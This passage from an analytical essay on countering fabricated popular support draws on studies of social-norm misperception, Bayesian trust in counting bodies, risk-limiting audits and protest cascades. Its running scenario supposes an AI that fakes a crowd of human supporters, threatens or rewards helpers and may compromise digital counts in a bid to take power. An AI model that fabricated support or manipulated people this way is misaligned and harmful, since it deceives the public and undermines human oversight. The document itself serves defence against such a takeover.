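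None of these experiments let people believe that a human majority disagreed with them and then revealed that most of that majority was AI. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still listed as a research priority the question of when coordinated fake participation becomes influential.

### When people find out that others agree with them

The best evidence that learning the true number can change behavior comes from Saudi Arabia. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed, even though the average participant knew half of their group.

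The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, each man could choose a gift card or a service that would help his wife find a job. Of the men who had heard the true number, 32% chose the job service, compared with 23% of those who hadn't. The increase came entirely from men who had underestimated the support around them.

The effect was still present three to five months later, when 16% of the men who had heard the true number said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. For job interviews, the figures were 6% and 1%. The sample was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

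In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls, which paid 20% more. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for that work from 15% to 26%.

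People might have claimed to support working women only because it sounded modern. To check, the researchers used a list experiment in half of the national survey, so that nobody had to reveal their view on this issue. It put support at 80%, almost the same as when people were asked directly.

*Misperceptions About Others* (2022), a review by Leonardo Bursztyn and David Yang, found mistakes like these in many areas of life. People usually err in the same direction, so a single correct figure can shift many people's estimates the same way. The errors tend to be larger when people judge groups they don't belong to.

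The wording of the question matters, though. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh. Like the men in the original study, the students underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was very different for questions about how women's work affects families. Telling people the true figure on one question may therefore do little to correct a misunderstanding on a related one.

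In Saudi Arabia, most people who learned the true number found that more people agreed with them than they had thought, and some then did what they already wanted to do. Exposing an AI's crowd of supporters as fabricated could have the same effect on its silent opponents. If most people dislike the AI but think their neighbors support it, an honest count would make it easier for them to refuse to cooperate.

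The study is much less informative about people who learn that they are in the minority. Only 65 of the 500 men opposed women working. Their sign-up rate also seemed to rise, by about 11 percentage points, but in such a small group that could be chance. It is therefore unclear whether people who sincerely support the AI would fall silent or carry on when they learn how few they are.

### When a true number keeps people at home

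A true number can also make people less active. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied more than 1,200 university students before Hong Kong's annual July 1 democracy march in 2016. A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go and how many classmates they expected to go. The day before, they told a randomly selected group of the students how many classmates were planning to go. After the march, they asked who had gone.

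When students heard the true number, those who had underestimated how many classmates would march raised their estimates and became less likely to march themselves. Those who had overestimated it lowered their estimates and became more likely to march. Granovetter's threshold model predicts the opposite.

Cantoni and colleagues found some evidence for three explanations:

- A march needs a certain number of people to have an effect. If enough others are going, one more person can stay at home and still enjoy the result.
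- A larger march is more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown, and some students may have worried more about the crackdown.
- Joining a small march says more about a person's commitment than joining a large one.

The march was part of a long-running movement, and Hong Kong's government still protected basic rights of protest at the time. Cantoni and colleagues expect people to follow the crowd more when a single confrontation will either remove a dictator or crush the opposition. A sudden attempt by an AI to take power would probably be more like such a confrontation than like an annual march. But if the attempt lasted months, an announcement that 80% of the public opposed the AI could lead many people to leave the resistance to others. The government could reduce this risk by also saying how many people it still needs and for what, such as 3,000 volunteers to run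 a water system by hand.

### Who is popular and who will win

The Saudi men had to live among their neighbors, and the Hong Kong students had a cause. An opportunist mainly wants to end up on the winning side. Let *p* be the chance that the AI wins. Let *R* be how much better off its helpers would then be than people who stayed out, and *C* how much worse off they would be if it lost. Joining pays if

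*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*R* + *C*). Someone who could gain as much as they could lose will join if they think the AI has a better than 50% chance.

The number of supporters doesn't appear in this formula, so it can affect the decision only by changing *p*, *R* or *C*. Suppose people think a crowd of a million is four times as likely to appear if the AI is going to win as if it is going to lose. By Bayes' rule, seeing the crowd multiplies their estimate of the AI's odds of winning by four. A convincing count that shows the crowd is fabricated removes that evidence.

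| What the person already believes about the AI | Chance of victory before the crowd | With the crowd | After the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It controls little | 25% | 57% | 25% |
| It already controls the power grid and the banks | 90% | 97% | 90% |

The first person passes the 50% threshold only because of the crowd, so learning the true count gives them a good reason to leave, provided they learn it before doing something they can't undo. The second person would have joined without a crowd and has no reason to leave now. If the AI offers rewards nine times as large as the possible loss, the threshold falls to 10%, and the count won't change the first person's decision either.

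Exposing a fake crowd can also change what people think of the AI behind it. They may conclude that it faked the crowd because it was weak, or they may be impressed that it invented a million people and fooled a whole country for a week. Whoever publishes the true count should therefore explain how the AI made the crowd and what it cost. A crowd that anyone could have bought for 50 cents a head, like the fake comments to the FCC, doesn't show unusual power.

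Numbers matter more if the AI can't win without human help. Each person who joins then makes victory more likely, which attracts others, and a low count can stop this process. But a national headcount may cover the wrong people. Suppose the AI needs grid engineers and claims that 1,500 of the country's 2,000 have joined. An undecided engineer would learn far more from an anonymous survey of those 2,000 than from a poll of the public. If only 60 say they support the AI, it probably can't run the grid, and the engineer is safer refusing.

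If the AI already has enough machines, money and weapons of its own, even a perfect count showing that it has no human supporters wouldn't make it less likely to win. The count would remove one reason to join, the feeling that everyone else is joining, but the AI's real power, its promises and its threats would remain. Some opportunists might even be more inclined to join, because each helper's share of a reward is larger when a thousand people split it than when a million do. Governments would then have to take away some of the AI's power, protect people who refuse it, or offer an amnesty to those who leave.

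A fairly cheap experiment could test whether people distinguish a side's popularity from its chance of winning. Participants would choose a red or a blue team, and everyone on the winning team would get a cash prize. They would first see a count for red that included computer players, and later the number of real people. In one version, the team with more real people would win. In the other, a random draw would already have decided the winner, regardless of team size. If people left red in the first version but stayed in the second, that would suggest they care about numbers only when numbers affect the result. If they left in both, they were probably treating the crowd as evidence about the draw or just following it. In that case, an accurate count might reduce support even for an AI that doesn't need supporters to win.

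## Choosing a counting body that doubters will believe

A count can persuade people to leave a fabricated crowd only if they believe the count. Venezuela's opposition published tally sheets from about 83% of the voting machines, and the government called them forgeries. Most people can't check such evidence themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust whoever produced it.

### How far a report should change someone's mind

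Bayes' rule shows how much a report is worth to a reader:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the report if it is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false).

Suppose a counting body reports "small crowd" 95% of the time when the crowd is small, and an undecided reader starts out 50% sure that the crowd was small. If the reader thinks the body would also report "small" 5% of the time when the crowd was large, the report multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the reader's belief to 95%. If the reader thinks the body would do so 60% of the time, the report multiplies the odds by only about 1.6 and raises belief to 61%.

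| Chance of hearing "small" if the crowd is large | Belief after one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 60% | 61% | 71% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

Better counting would hardly help the body in the 60% row. If it eliminated every honest mistake and always recognized a small crowd, the 60% would fall to 55%, which is how often the reader expects it to lie. Belief would rise from 61% to just 65%. Technique matters a great deal for a body that people already trust, because honest error is then the main thing that can go wrong, but distrust of the counter is what limits belief among most people who doubt a political count.

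A second body in the same row raises belief to 71% only if the two are independent. If one party controls both, the second report adds nothing. A reader who sees an even chance that one party controls both should raise their belief only to about 66%. It would take seven independent bodies of this kind to match a single trusted one.

Readers also start with different beliefs about the crowd's size. Someone who is 90% sure that the crowd is large would put the chance of a small crowd at only 15% after the distrusted body reports one, but at 68% after a trusted body does. One reader may also trust a body that another expects to lie. Whoever commissions a count should therefore pick a counter that the doubters respect, even if experts would choose a different one.

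### Who might control the counter

Doubters often have good reasons. An issuer under political control can create credentials for people who don't exist or withhold them from real people. Suppose a million supporters of a proposal and a million opponents apply, and the issuer delays a fifth of the supporters until after the count. Measured support falls from 50% to 44%. An auditor who visits a random sample of credential holders will find that every one is real, because the missing people aren't on the list. To detect the delay, the auditor has to follow a random sample of applicants and compare how long supporters and opponents wait.

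Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, warns in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that the opaque algorithms many services use to keep out bots let operators exclude users they dislike without anyone noticing. He hopes that proof of personhood will do better, but it won't if the issuer judges applicants with software that nobody else can inspect.

In China the state both verifies people and polices what they say. Internet, telephone and banking companies must already register their customers' real names, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). Since July 2025 people have been able to use a national internet ID from the Ministry of Public Security instead of giving documents to each website. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau (2026) describes the ID as voluntary and free, and says that 40 million people had obtained one by July 2026.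 It also says that websites no longer receive the real identities of people who log in with it.

That does protect people from careless companies. But in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025), Shane Yi of Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an activist network, says the authorities can "effectively erase your entire online existence" by revoking an ID. Previously, someone banned from one platform could still use others.

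Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) describes the rules for a second system. Eleven government and financial bodies issued them in November 2026, and they take effect in March 2027. The rules encourage people to link a permanent digital identity to their taxes, travel, digital currency and online accounts, though this identity, too, is officially voluntary. A government-authorized operator will run the underlying database, and the rules set up no independent oversight.

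A petition based on such IDs could count each person once. But if critics expect to lose their accounts, few will sign, whether there are ten thousand of them or ten million. A low count would then be almost no evidence of how many critics there are, even if the state counted the signatures honestly.

Private issuers have interests too. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded World. Trevor Traina, an executive at World's developer, Tools for Humanity, says this is "the absolute opposite" of a conflict of interest, according to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026). He argues that Altman foresaw the problem and helped build a solution, and that any company can use World's open protocol. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, expects people to distrust a solution from someone who helped create the problem.

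World also denies that it is a "centralizing force". In a white paper quoted in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, World argues that without proof of personhood, influence goes to whoever can afford bots and purchased accounts. Biometric Update isn't persuaded and thinks the whole project looks like a bid for dominance. World is probably right about bots, but its argument doesn't address who controls proof of personhood. Even if an open protocol lets outsiders check proofs, World still decides who gets a credential.

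There is no evidence that World has altered a count to help OpenAI. But if a count of World IDs found that millions of people wanted an OpenAI system to run their ministries, a doubter could reasonably point to Altman's roles in both World and OpenAI and ask for a second count by somebody else. The same conflict of interest would make the result more believable if the count found hardly any such people.

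Officials can also use real fabrication as a reason to pressure honest counters. On October 21, 2026, the day after Wedgewood Polls confessed to inventing its surveys, Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr posted a warning about "entirely Fake Polls and Suppression Polls". The New Republic's *FCC Threatens Broadcasters Over Polls Predicting Disaster for GOP* quotes the post, in which Carr reminded broadcasters that their licenses prohibit news distortion and hoaxes. He did not name any poll or station.

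Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, agreed that pollsters who deliberately mislead the public should answer for it, but said the rules don't apply to a station that reports public polling data in good faith, according to Common Dreams' *‘This Is Dangerous’*. That Friday she wrote to the broadcasters' trade association that the commission had no authority to act without clear evidence, according to TheWrap's *Lone FCC Democrat Urges Broadcasters to Push Back*. Nine former officials, including a Republican and a Democratic ex-chairman, called the warning an attempt to intimidate stations into censoring themselves, according to UA.News' *FCC Chair Brendan Carr warns broadcasters over fake polls*.

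Carr could point to a case of fraud. But a station can't easily prove that a poll is sound, and it can avoid trouble by dropping polls the government dislikes. Viewers would then see a biased selection even if every pollster were honest, and they would learn less from each poll that aired.

### Whether audits reassure the losing side

Researchers haven't tested what convinces people who believed in a fabricated crowd. The closest evidence concerns voters who doubt an election their side lost.

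An accurate count is not always enough to convince doubters. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compiled the results of local recounts, which officials had never done. Many supporters of Donald Trump nevertheless continued to doubt US elections. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think US elections are fair* draws on a survey that followed the same 6,175 adults from 2020 to 2024. Trump's supporters became much more likely to call elections fair after he won in 2024. According to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Voter confidence*, research has found no clear causal link between confidence and some of the most prominent election practices, such as voter ID laws.

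Audits seem to help a little, and it matters who carries them out. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans about imaginary elections. They told one group only that a Democrat had won the presidency. Other groups also heard that an audit had confirmed the winner, and some heard that the audit had changed the vote total by 0.02% or 1%. In a separate experiment, people compared audits that differed in features such as size, who ran them and how officials announced the results.

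An audit that found a typical number of errors raised confidence in vote counting only slightly, if at all. Who ran the audit and how the public heard about it mattered more than the number of errors, unless that number was exceptionally large. Republicans started with less confidence in vote counting, but Jaffe and colleagues found no broad difference between the parties in how much audits reassured them. A counting body can probably publish its small mistakes without losing much trust, and should be more concerned with who audits it.

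In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of presenting audits by surveying about 2,400 Florida voters. Some saw their own county's audit report, some saw an interactive website where Leon County's voters can look at images of the actual ballots, and some saw neither. Case and colleagues conclude that seeing an audit can increase confidence and that the interactive format "shows promise".

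In *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, people who saw a graphic about one place's election audit became more confident in that place's elections than people who saw a graphic about recycling. Their confidence in elections elsewhere didn't seem to change. So a counting body that has audited one petition well may have to earn trust again on the next.

In the largest of these experiments, described in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey (2024) emphasized to some of 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterms that both parties oversee the election. This raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans, perhaps because they felt that the election no longer needed their vote. The Hong Kong students reacted similarly when they learned that more classmates would march. A government that publishes a reassuring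 count should be prepared for some people to participate less.

A gain of 5 points is useful but modest. It was also a gain among ordinary voters, and someone who has already helped an AI and fears punishment would presumably be harder to persuade.

### Making a count harder to dismiss

Rival observers also guard against false totals. If an ally and an opponent of a campaign sign the same total, it can be false only if both lied or made the same mistake. Each should keep a copy of the records so that neither can change them later.

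The ally's signature is especially valuable on a result that hurts the ally. Suppose a union supports the AI-run ministry and would rather stay silent than embarrass its own side. It reports a small crowd only 40% of the time when the crowd is small, and 2% of the time when the crowd is large. Such a report multiplies the odds that the crowd was small by 20, which takes an undecided reader from 50% to 95% confidence, even though the union is biased and often evasive. General Matthei, a member of Pinochet's junta, was credible for the same reason when he told reporters that the No side had won.

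A forger can plant false allies who announce that they have changed their minds, so an ally's report is convincing only if the ally's interest is genuine and people knew about it before the dispute.

A body can also mislead people without inventing anything. Suppose each of its polls has a 5% chance of finding a small crowd when the crowd is really large. If it runs ten polls and publishes only the one it likes best, the chance of getting at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. An undecided reader who knew this would end up 71% confident that the crowd was small, instead of 95%. To prevent this, the body should announce the question, the sample and the publication date beforehand, then publish the result whatever it is. The announcement should also define "small", because otherwise each side will choose a definition after seeing the number.

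Raw evidence helps people who distrust the counting body but trust somebody able to check its work. Few citizens will examine 30,000 tally sheets or recalculate a petition's proofs, but a newspaper or an opposition party can do it for them. They need to be able to compare the evidence with records the body doesn't control, such as the copies of tally sheets that party witnesses took home.

If several issuers supply the credentials, doubters can remove the one they distrust and recount. Suppose issuer A's members give 50,000 responses with 30% support, B's give 30,000 with 35%, and C's give 20,000 with 40%. Overall support is 33.5%. Without A it is 37%, without B 33%, and without C 32%, so no single captured issuer could be hiding true support of 60% among these people. The recount can't rule out collusion between issuers, and it doesn't show what everyone else in the country thinks.

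Random audits let a body show that it counted correctly without repeating the whole count. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. Verified Voting (2025), a US group that promotes such audits, explains that if the announced winner actually lost, the audit will very probably lead to a full hand count that corrects the result before it becomes official.

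One version of the audit uses the same arithmetic as the belief example. Suppose the announced winner has 60% of a two-way vote. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random, multiplying the score by 1.2 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.8 for each ballot for the loser. They can stop when the score passes 20. If the announced winner didn't really win, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20. If the 60% figure is correct, the auditors need about 150 ballots on average, however many people voted. If the announced share is 52% and correct, they need about 3,700. If they roll dice in public to pick the ballots, nobody can know in advance which ones to tamper with.

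Whoever pays for the count of a disputed crowd could ask each side to propose counters and let each reject some of the other's, as lawyers can reject jurors in some countries. Both sides could also say publicly, before the count, what result would change their minds. A campaign that had accepted the counter and the method would find it more awkward to call the result a fraud, though it might still do so. It might also refuse to propose anyone, but then the public would know it had refused.

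### When an AI may control the computers

If an AI may have broken into the computers that count people, several digital counts that agree may be no better evidence than one, because the AI could control the online polls, credential issuers and platform totals alike. Even if the AI hadn't broken in, a rumor that it had could discredit an honest count, and the logs that might disprove the rumor are digital too. Such a rumor wouldn't sound absurd after the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the weaknesses that AI companies have since reported in the internet's cryptography.

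Computer scientists call a voting system software-independent if an undetected change in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper records can give a system this property. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that a risk-limiting audit requires a paper record of each vote that the voter could check. Hand-marked ballots are safest because a compromised ballot-printing machine could print the wrong choice, and many voters would not check.

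Officials could use the same principle for a poll on whether people support an AI:

1. Interviewers work from printed street maps. They knock on every tenth door from a starting point chosen by dice, so they don't need an electronic register that the AI might have altered.
2. Each person selected marks a slip of paper in private and drops it into a sealed box.
3. In each town, people from rival sides open the box together, count aloud and sign several copies of the total.
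4. They put one copy on the wall of the town hall, and each side keeps another.
5. Couriers take copies to the capital, where both sides add up the totals by hand.

Twenty slips from each of 100 randomly chosen towns would easily distinguish 35% support from 60%. The AI might still broadcast a false national figure, so the published result should list every town's total, which anyone can then check at the town hall. If the AI had altered the totals of 20 of the 100 towns, someone who checked ten towns at random would miss this about one time in ten, and someone who checked 20 would miss it less than one time in a hundred.

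Paper doesn't protect people from bribes or threats, and the AI could recruit interviewers or send couriers false orders by phone. But to change the result, it would have to corrupt many people in many places, and some of them would probably talk. That is much harder than changing a number in one database. However, collecting slips from a hundred towns takes much longer than running an online poll.

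Small groups can count themselves faster. The 40 engineers at a power station know one another, so they don't need credentials to prove they are human. They can put unsigned slips in a box, count them together and send two colleagues to the next station with the result. Anyone who knows those colleagues has good reason to believe them. But a unanimous result reveals how everyone answered, so an engineer who fears the AI's supporters may not answer honestly.

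### How much trust an opportunist needs

Opportunists don't have to trust a count completely. They only need to know whether joining is a good bet, and a rough signal of the crowd's size may be enough for that.

Consider again the person who would join an AI if its chance of winning were above 50%. This person puts the chance at 57% if the AI's crowd is real and 25% if it is fake. If they are 80% sure that the crowd is real, the AI's overall chance is

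0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 25% = 51%,

so they join. Now the distrusted body from the 60% row reports that the crowd is fake. The person becomes 72% sure that it is real, the AI's chance falls to 48%, and they stay out. A report that hardly changed what they believed was enough to change what they did.

The same report wouldn't deter someone who began 95% sure that the crowd was real, because that person would still give the AI a 55% chance. A better counting body would persuade them if they thought it would wrongly call a real crowd fake no more than about 17% of the time.

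An opportunist who distrusts a count may still respond to it because other people trust it. An engineer who thinks the counters are liars, but sees that most colleagues believe them, can expect fewer colleagues to join the AI. If the AI needs those colleagues, its chance of winning falls whether or not the count is true. A counting body therefore needs to convince enough of the people the AI depends on, but not every doubter.

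These are good reasons not to wait for a counter that everyone accepts. But an AI can send rough signals too, for example by setting up a pollster that reports a huge crowd. If the first person trusts this pollster exactly as little as the other body, the two reports cancel out, and the person is back at 80% and joins. It would take seven such pollsters to outweigh one body that the person trusts, and that would work only if the person didn't realize the AI ran them all.

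## Counting fast enough to stop a cascade

An allegiance cascade is a run of people changing sides because others seem to have done so. The verification delay is the time from when a claimed crowd appears to when a credible count is published. An engineer who has to choose a side on Tuesday can't use a count published on Friday. If the delay is too long, real people will already have joined the fake ones, and exposing the fakes may no longer stop the cascade.

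### One fake supporter in a crowd of a hundred

Granovetter showed how finely balanced a cascade can be by comparing two crowds of 100 people. In the first, the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and each person who joins brings in the next until all 100 are rioting. The second crowd is identical except that the person with a threshold of 1 now has a threshold of 2. The first person still riots, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting.

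Now suppose a forger adds one fake supporter to the second crowd.

| Round | Real supporters | Supporters people see | Who joins next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Both people with a threshold of 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | The people with thresholds of 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | The people with thresholds of 5 and 6 |
| 49 | 99 | 100 | The person with a threshold of 99 |
| 50 | 100 | 101 | Nobody is left |

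If someone exposes the fake before round 1, people see one supporter again and the cascade never starts. If the exposure comes just after round 1, three real supporters remain, enough for the person with a threshold of 3 to join. Then the person with a threshold of 4 joins, and so on. Everyone still joins, though one at a time instead of two. The false popularity has become real, as it did for most songs in Salganik and Watts's music market.

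A checker would have even less time with some crowds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, imagine a group in which everyone badly wants to act but has a threshold of 1, so everyone would wait indefinitely for someone else to go first. A single fake supporter would bring out the whole group at once.

Other crowds give a checker more time. Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, twenty people have thresholds of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40, and the other 79 all have a threshold of 40. A forger adds 20 fakes. The number of real supporters rises from 1 to 11, 16, 19 and 20 over four rounds, then jumps to 100 in the fifth. A checker who exposes the fakes in the first four rounds keeps the crowd at 20 or fewer, because the other 80 people are still waiting to see 40 supporters. But nobody can see other people's thresholds, so the checker doesn't know how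 many rounds are left.

Granovetter's simple model assumes that people who join never leave. If they could leave when support fell below their thresholds, the 20 supporters in the last example would fall to one or two after the exposure. People might also leave because they felt deceived. In the crowd with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on, if one supporter left for good after the exposure, growth would stop, whatever stage it had reached. If one of eleven real supporters left, for example, the next person would need to see eleven but would see only ten. Few real crowds are likely to be this sensitive to one departure.

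The model also assumes that people always follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a small chance of joining too early, holding back or dropping out. Some crowds that would otherwise have stalled then grew on their own, and these chance effects were stronger in larger groups. So if many people do want to join, exposing a fake may only delay a cascade, because one impulsive person can later set it off by joining early.

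People also respond to the supporters they can see, who may be a few friends or colleagues rather than the whole crowd. A forger can place fake supporters where the people who are most easily swayed will notice them. The correction then has to reach those same people, and a statement on national television may not reach a group chat of power station staff.

### How fast people have changed sides

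If the number of real joiners doubles every *d* days and a check takes *t* days, then

joiners after the check = joiners before it × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*).

If the number of real joiners doubles every two days, 1,000 will grow to 32,000 during a ten-day check but only to 4,000 during a four-day one. The formula also gives the time available for a check, which is about ten days if 1,000 people have joined and the movement can sustain itself without fakes once it has 30,000. No crowd can keep doubling for long, so the formula applies only to the early stages.

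The 1989 protests in Leipzig are a real example. East Germans marched there on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from September 25 to December 18, according to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann. The table compares the numbers in a chronology on leipzig.travel, a visitor website, with other estimates.

| Monday in 1989 | Chronology | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
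| September 25 | 5,000 | |
| October 2 | 20,000 | |
| October 9 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| October 16 | 150,000 | At least 100,000 |
| October 23 | 300,000 | More than 100,000; 150,000; 250,000 |
| November 6 | 400,000 | More than 300,000 |

According to the chronology, turnout grew sixtyfold in the first four weeks, doubling about every five days. In the first two weeks, the doubling time was less than four days. If only 100,000 people marched on October 23, the doubling time over the four weeks was six and a half days, so even a large error in the count doesn't change it very much.

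On October 2, police brutally broke up the march. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* describes how 8,000 police were standing by a week later but retreated from 70,000 marchers. The Berlin Wall opened on November 9, 45 days after the first of these marches. A ten-day check would have finished before the decisive march on October 9 if it had begun on September 25, but not if it had begun on October 2.

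Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* interprets the marches as a cascade that revealed hidden information about the regime to the public. Many marchers had presumably disliked the regime for years, so the figures measure how fast people showed their opposition. People may take longer to change their minds.

Romania's revolution that December was much faster. *The Romanian Revolution*, a timeline from the European historical network ENRS, begins on December 14 with 30 to 40 parishioners protesting the eviction of their pastor in the city of Timişoara. On December 17 a crowd of 4,000 confronted military units, and the army opened fire. On December 21 about 100,000 people gathered in the city. By these rough figures, the crowd doubled about every 15 hours that week. On December 22 the army changed sides, and the dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, fled by helicopter. A ten-day check that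 began with the parishioners would have ended two days after he fled.

On December 21, the authorities bused thousands of people to a square in Bucharest to show support for Ceauşescu on national television, according to the Center for History and New Media's *The Unique Experience of Romania*. People in the crowd began to heckle and hiss. The broadcasters cut the feed, but viewers had already seen Ceauşescu trying to quiet the crowd, and protests broke out elsewhere in the city that day. The heckling discredited the show of support within minutes, without a headcount.

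More recently, Mallory McMorrow suspended her Senate campaign six days after Wedgewood's invented poll. The poll may not have been the main reason, but donors and volunteers can abandon a candidate before most checks are finished.

None of these speeds is a forecast of how fast an AI's supporters would come forward. A cascade might not start at all if few people secretly favor the AI. If many do, they might declare themselves faster than the marchers did, because posting a message takes less effort and courage than facing armed police.

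### Where the time goes

Some of the counts and exposures described earlier took hours, and others took years.

| Claimed support | What eventually settled or challenged it | Verification delay |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia's election, 2026 | A parallel vote tabulation | Hours |
| Venezuela's election, 2024 | Tally sheets from more than 70% of the machines | About a day |
| A national majority for some policy | A poll of an existing panel | Days |
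| Median's polls, 2026 | A confession | About two weeks |
| Letters for the 401(k) rule, 2026 | Press reports | About three months |
| Wedgewood's Michigan poll, 2026 | A confession, after a check of its data | 113 days |
| Stop Destroying Videogames, 2025 | A verified total | Almost six months |
| South Coast emails, 2025 | Press reports | About eight months |
| Research 2000's daily tracking poll | An exposure | More than a year |
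| Net neutrality comments, 2017 | An attorney general's investigation | About four years |

The figure for Research 2000 comes from Morris's *A troubling trend of fake polls* (2026). The panel figure covers only the interviews. YouGov's *Fraud Allegations in Minnesota* (2026) reports a three-day survey of 1,107 US adults, from December 30 to January 1, so a panel can work even over a holiday. Marquette Law School took a week to survey 1,514 adults online.

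Some of these cases never had a full count. For example, nobody has established how many of the South Coast emails were genuine, so by a strict definition the delay in that case hasn't ended.

Before a count can influence people, somebody has to suspect the crowd, count it, publish the result and be believed. In Wedgewood's case, the first step took most of the 113 days. Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne its raw data on October 15, according to a statement quoted in PJ Media's *A Pollster Just Admitted Faking Its Numbers, and The Fallout Is Huge!* (2026), and FiftyPlusOne confronted it on October 20. Nobody outside Wedgewood had the data for the first 108 days, and the check took the remaining five.

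Checking the data faster would have saved a few days at most, but requesting it earlier could have saved months. If FiftyPlusOne had received a file on June 29 and worked at the same pace, it would have finished on July 4, the day before McMorrow suspended her campaign. This estimate is optimistic, because FiftyPlusOne had no tip to follow in June and Wedgewood might have refused to share the data.

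For the European petition, the first step took no time because the checks didn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. The delay came from the checks and the handover. In Serbia, CRTA was fast because its observers were already in the polling stations when the count began.

Getting people to believe a count can take longer than all the other steps, so even if it reaches the public on time, the people who have to act on it may not accept it soon enough. Vučić conceded within two hours, but Venezuela's government never accepted the tally sheets that the opposition published.

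An attack may also need only a short time to succeed. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could harass politicians or journalists so heavily that they leave public life before monitors can tell the campaign from real criticism. Even if a later report could clear up what happened, the target might not return.

### Preparing before the crowd appears

Enrolling a country in a credential system takes years and recruiting a good probability panel takes months, so both have to exist before anyone needs them. A government could pay for a panel of 5,000 randomly chosen people and let an independent body run it. The body would keep the members' names secret and regularly replace some members, since an attacker who had the list could bribe or threaten them. It should also hold practice counts, because if nobody has contacted the panel for two years, most of its phone numbers may no longer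 work.

Regular polls on the same question give the body a baseline for judging a sudden crowd. If support for an AI-run ministry was 4% in each of the past six months and a campaign now claims 60%, the body has good reason to start a check the same day. The jump isn't proof of fraud, because real crowds can also appear suddenly. In May 1989, East Germany announced that 98.85% of voters had backed the official candidates. According to the chronology on leipzig.travel, about 10% had voted against them and a similar share had refused to vote. Even with the true figures, few people would have expected 70,000 marchers in Leipzig by October.

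A baseline can also help a forger. *Rationality, Revolution and Revolt* argues that a protest's political effect depends more on how far turnout exceeds expectations than on the turnout itself. If everyone knows that support was 4% last month, a fabricated 30% will shock people more than it would have without the poll. Regular polls are therefore most useful if the body can follow them with a quick check.

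Fixing publication dates beforehand also saves time, because the body can't then spend a week arguing about whether the result is ready. It could promise a first estimate after 24 hours, a second after three days and a final one after ten, whatever they show. Election observers may have good reason to wait for the official result, as Yiaga Africa did in Nigeria, but that rule would be a poor fit for a claimed crowd because there may never be an official count.

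The first estimate can be rough. Suppose 100 randomly chosen people have answered after a day and 35 support the ministry. The margin of error is about 9 points, so support is probably between 26% and 44%. That is too imprecise for a newspaper's monthly poll, but it is enough to reject a claim that 60% support the ministry.

Publishing several estimates raises the risk of a false alarm. If the body plans five updates and wants at most a 5% risk of error across all of them, it can allow a 1% risk for each. That widens the first range to about 23% to 47%, which still excludes 60%.

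### When a hurried count is wrong

Bias in the early replies is harder to deal with than chance error. People who answer a pollster within hours may differ from those who answer after a week. Serbia's earliest returns were skewed in a similar way and put the students 17 points too low. If the first 100 replies to the ministry poll had the same bias, true support could be above 60%, and the body would have called a real majority fake.

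A pollster can reduce this risk by choosing 150 people at random for the first estimate and trying to reach all of them, instead of using whichever 100 of 5,000 reply first. The pollster can also check how much the first replies in earlier polls usually differed from the final result. If the typical difference was 6 points, the published range should be at least 6 points wider on each side. The range would then be about 17% to 53%, which is still below the campaign's 60% but no longer rules out a majority.

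A fast count is also more likely to stay correct if it is reported as a minimum. On the day of the Leipzig march of October 23, the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germans Hold Big Protests* reported "more than 100,000" people. East German television said about 150,000, according to the Deutsche Kinemathek's *Aktuelle Kamera, October 23, 1989*. Later estimates are higher, including 250,000 in German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. They make the television figure look like a serious undercount, but the newspaper's minimum, though low, is still correct.

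A counting body can do the same by publishing a minimum or maximum that it is very unlikely to have to withdraw. For a protest, it might report the number of people visible in photographs taken at a single moment as a minimum, and add that others came and went. To challenge a fabricated crowd, it needs a maximum, which is harder to establish because supporters it hasn't yet confirmed may still be real. It can get a maximum from a random sample of the population.

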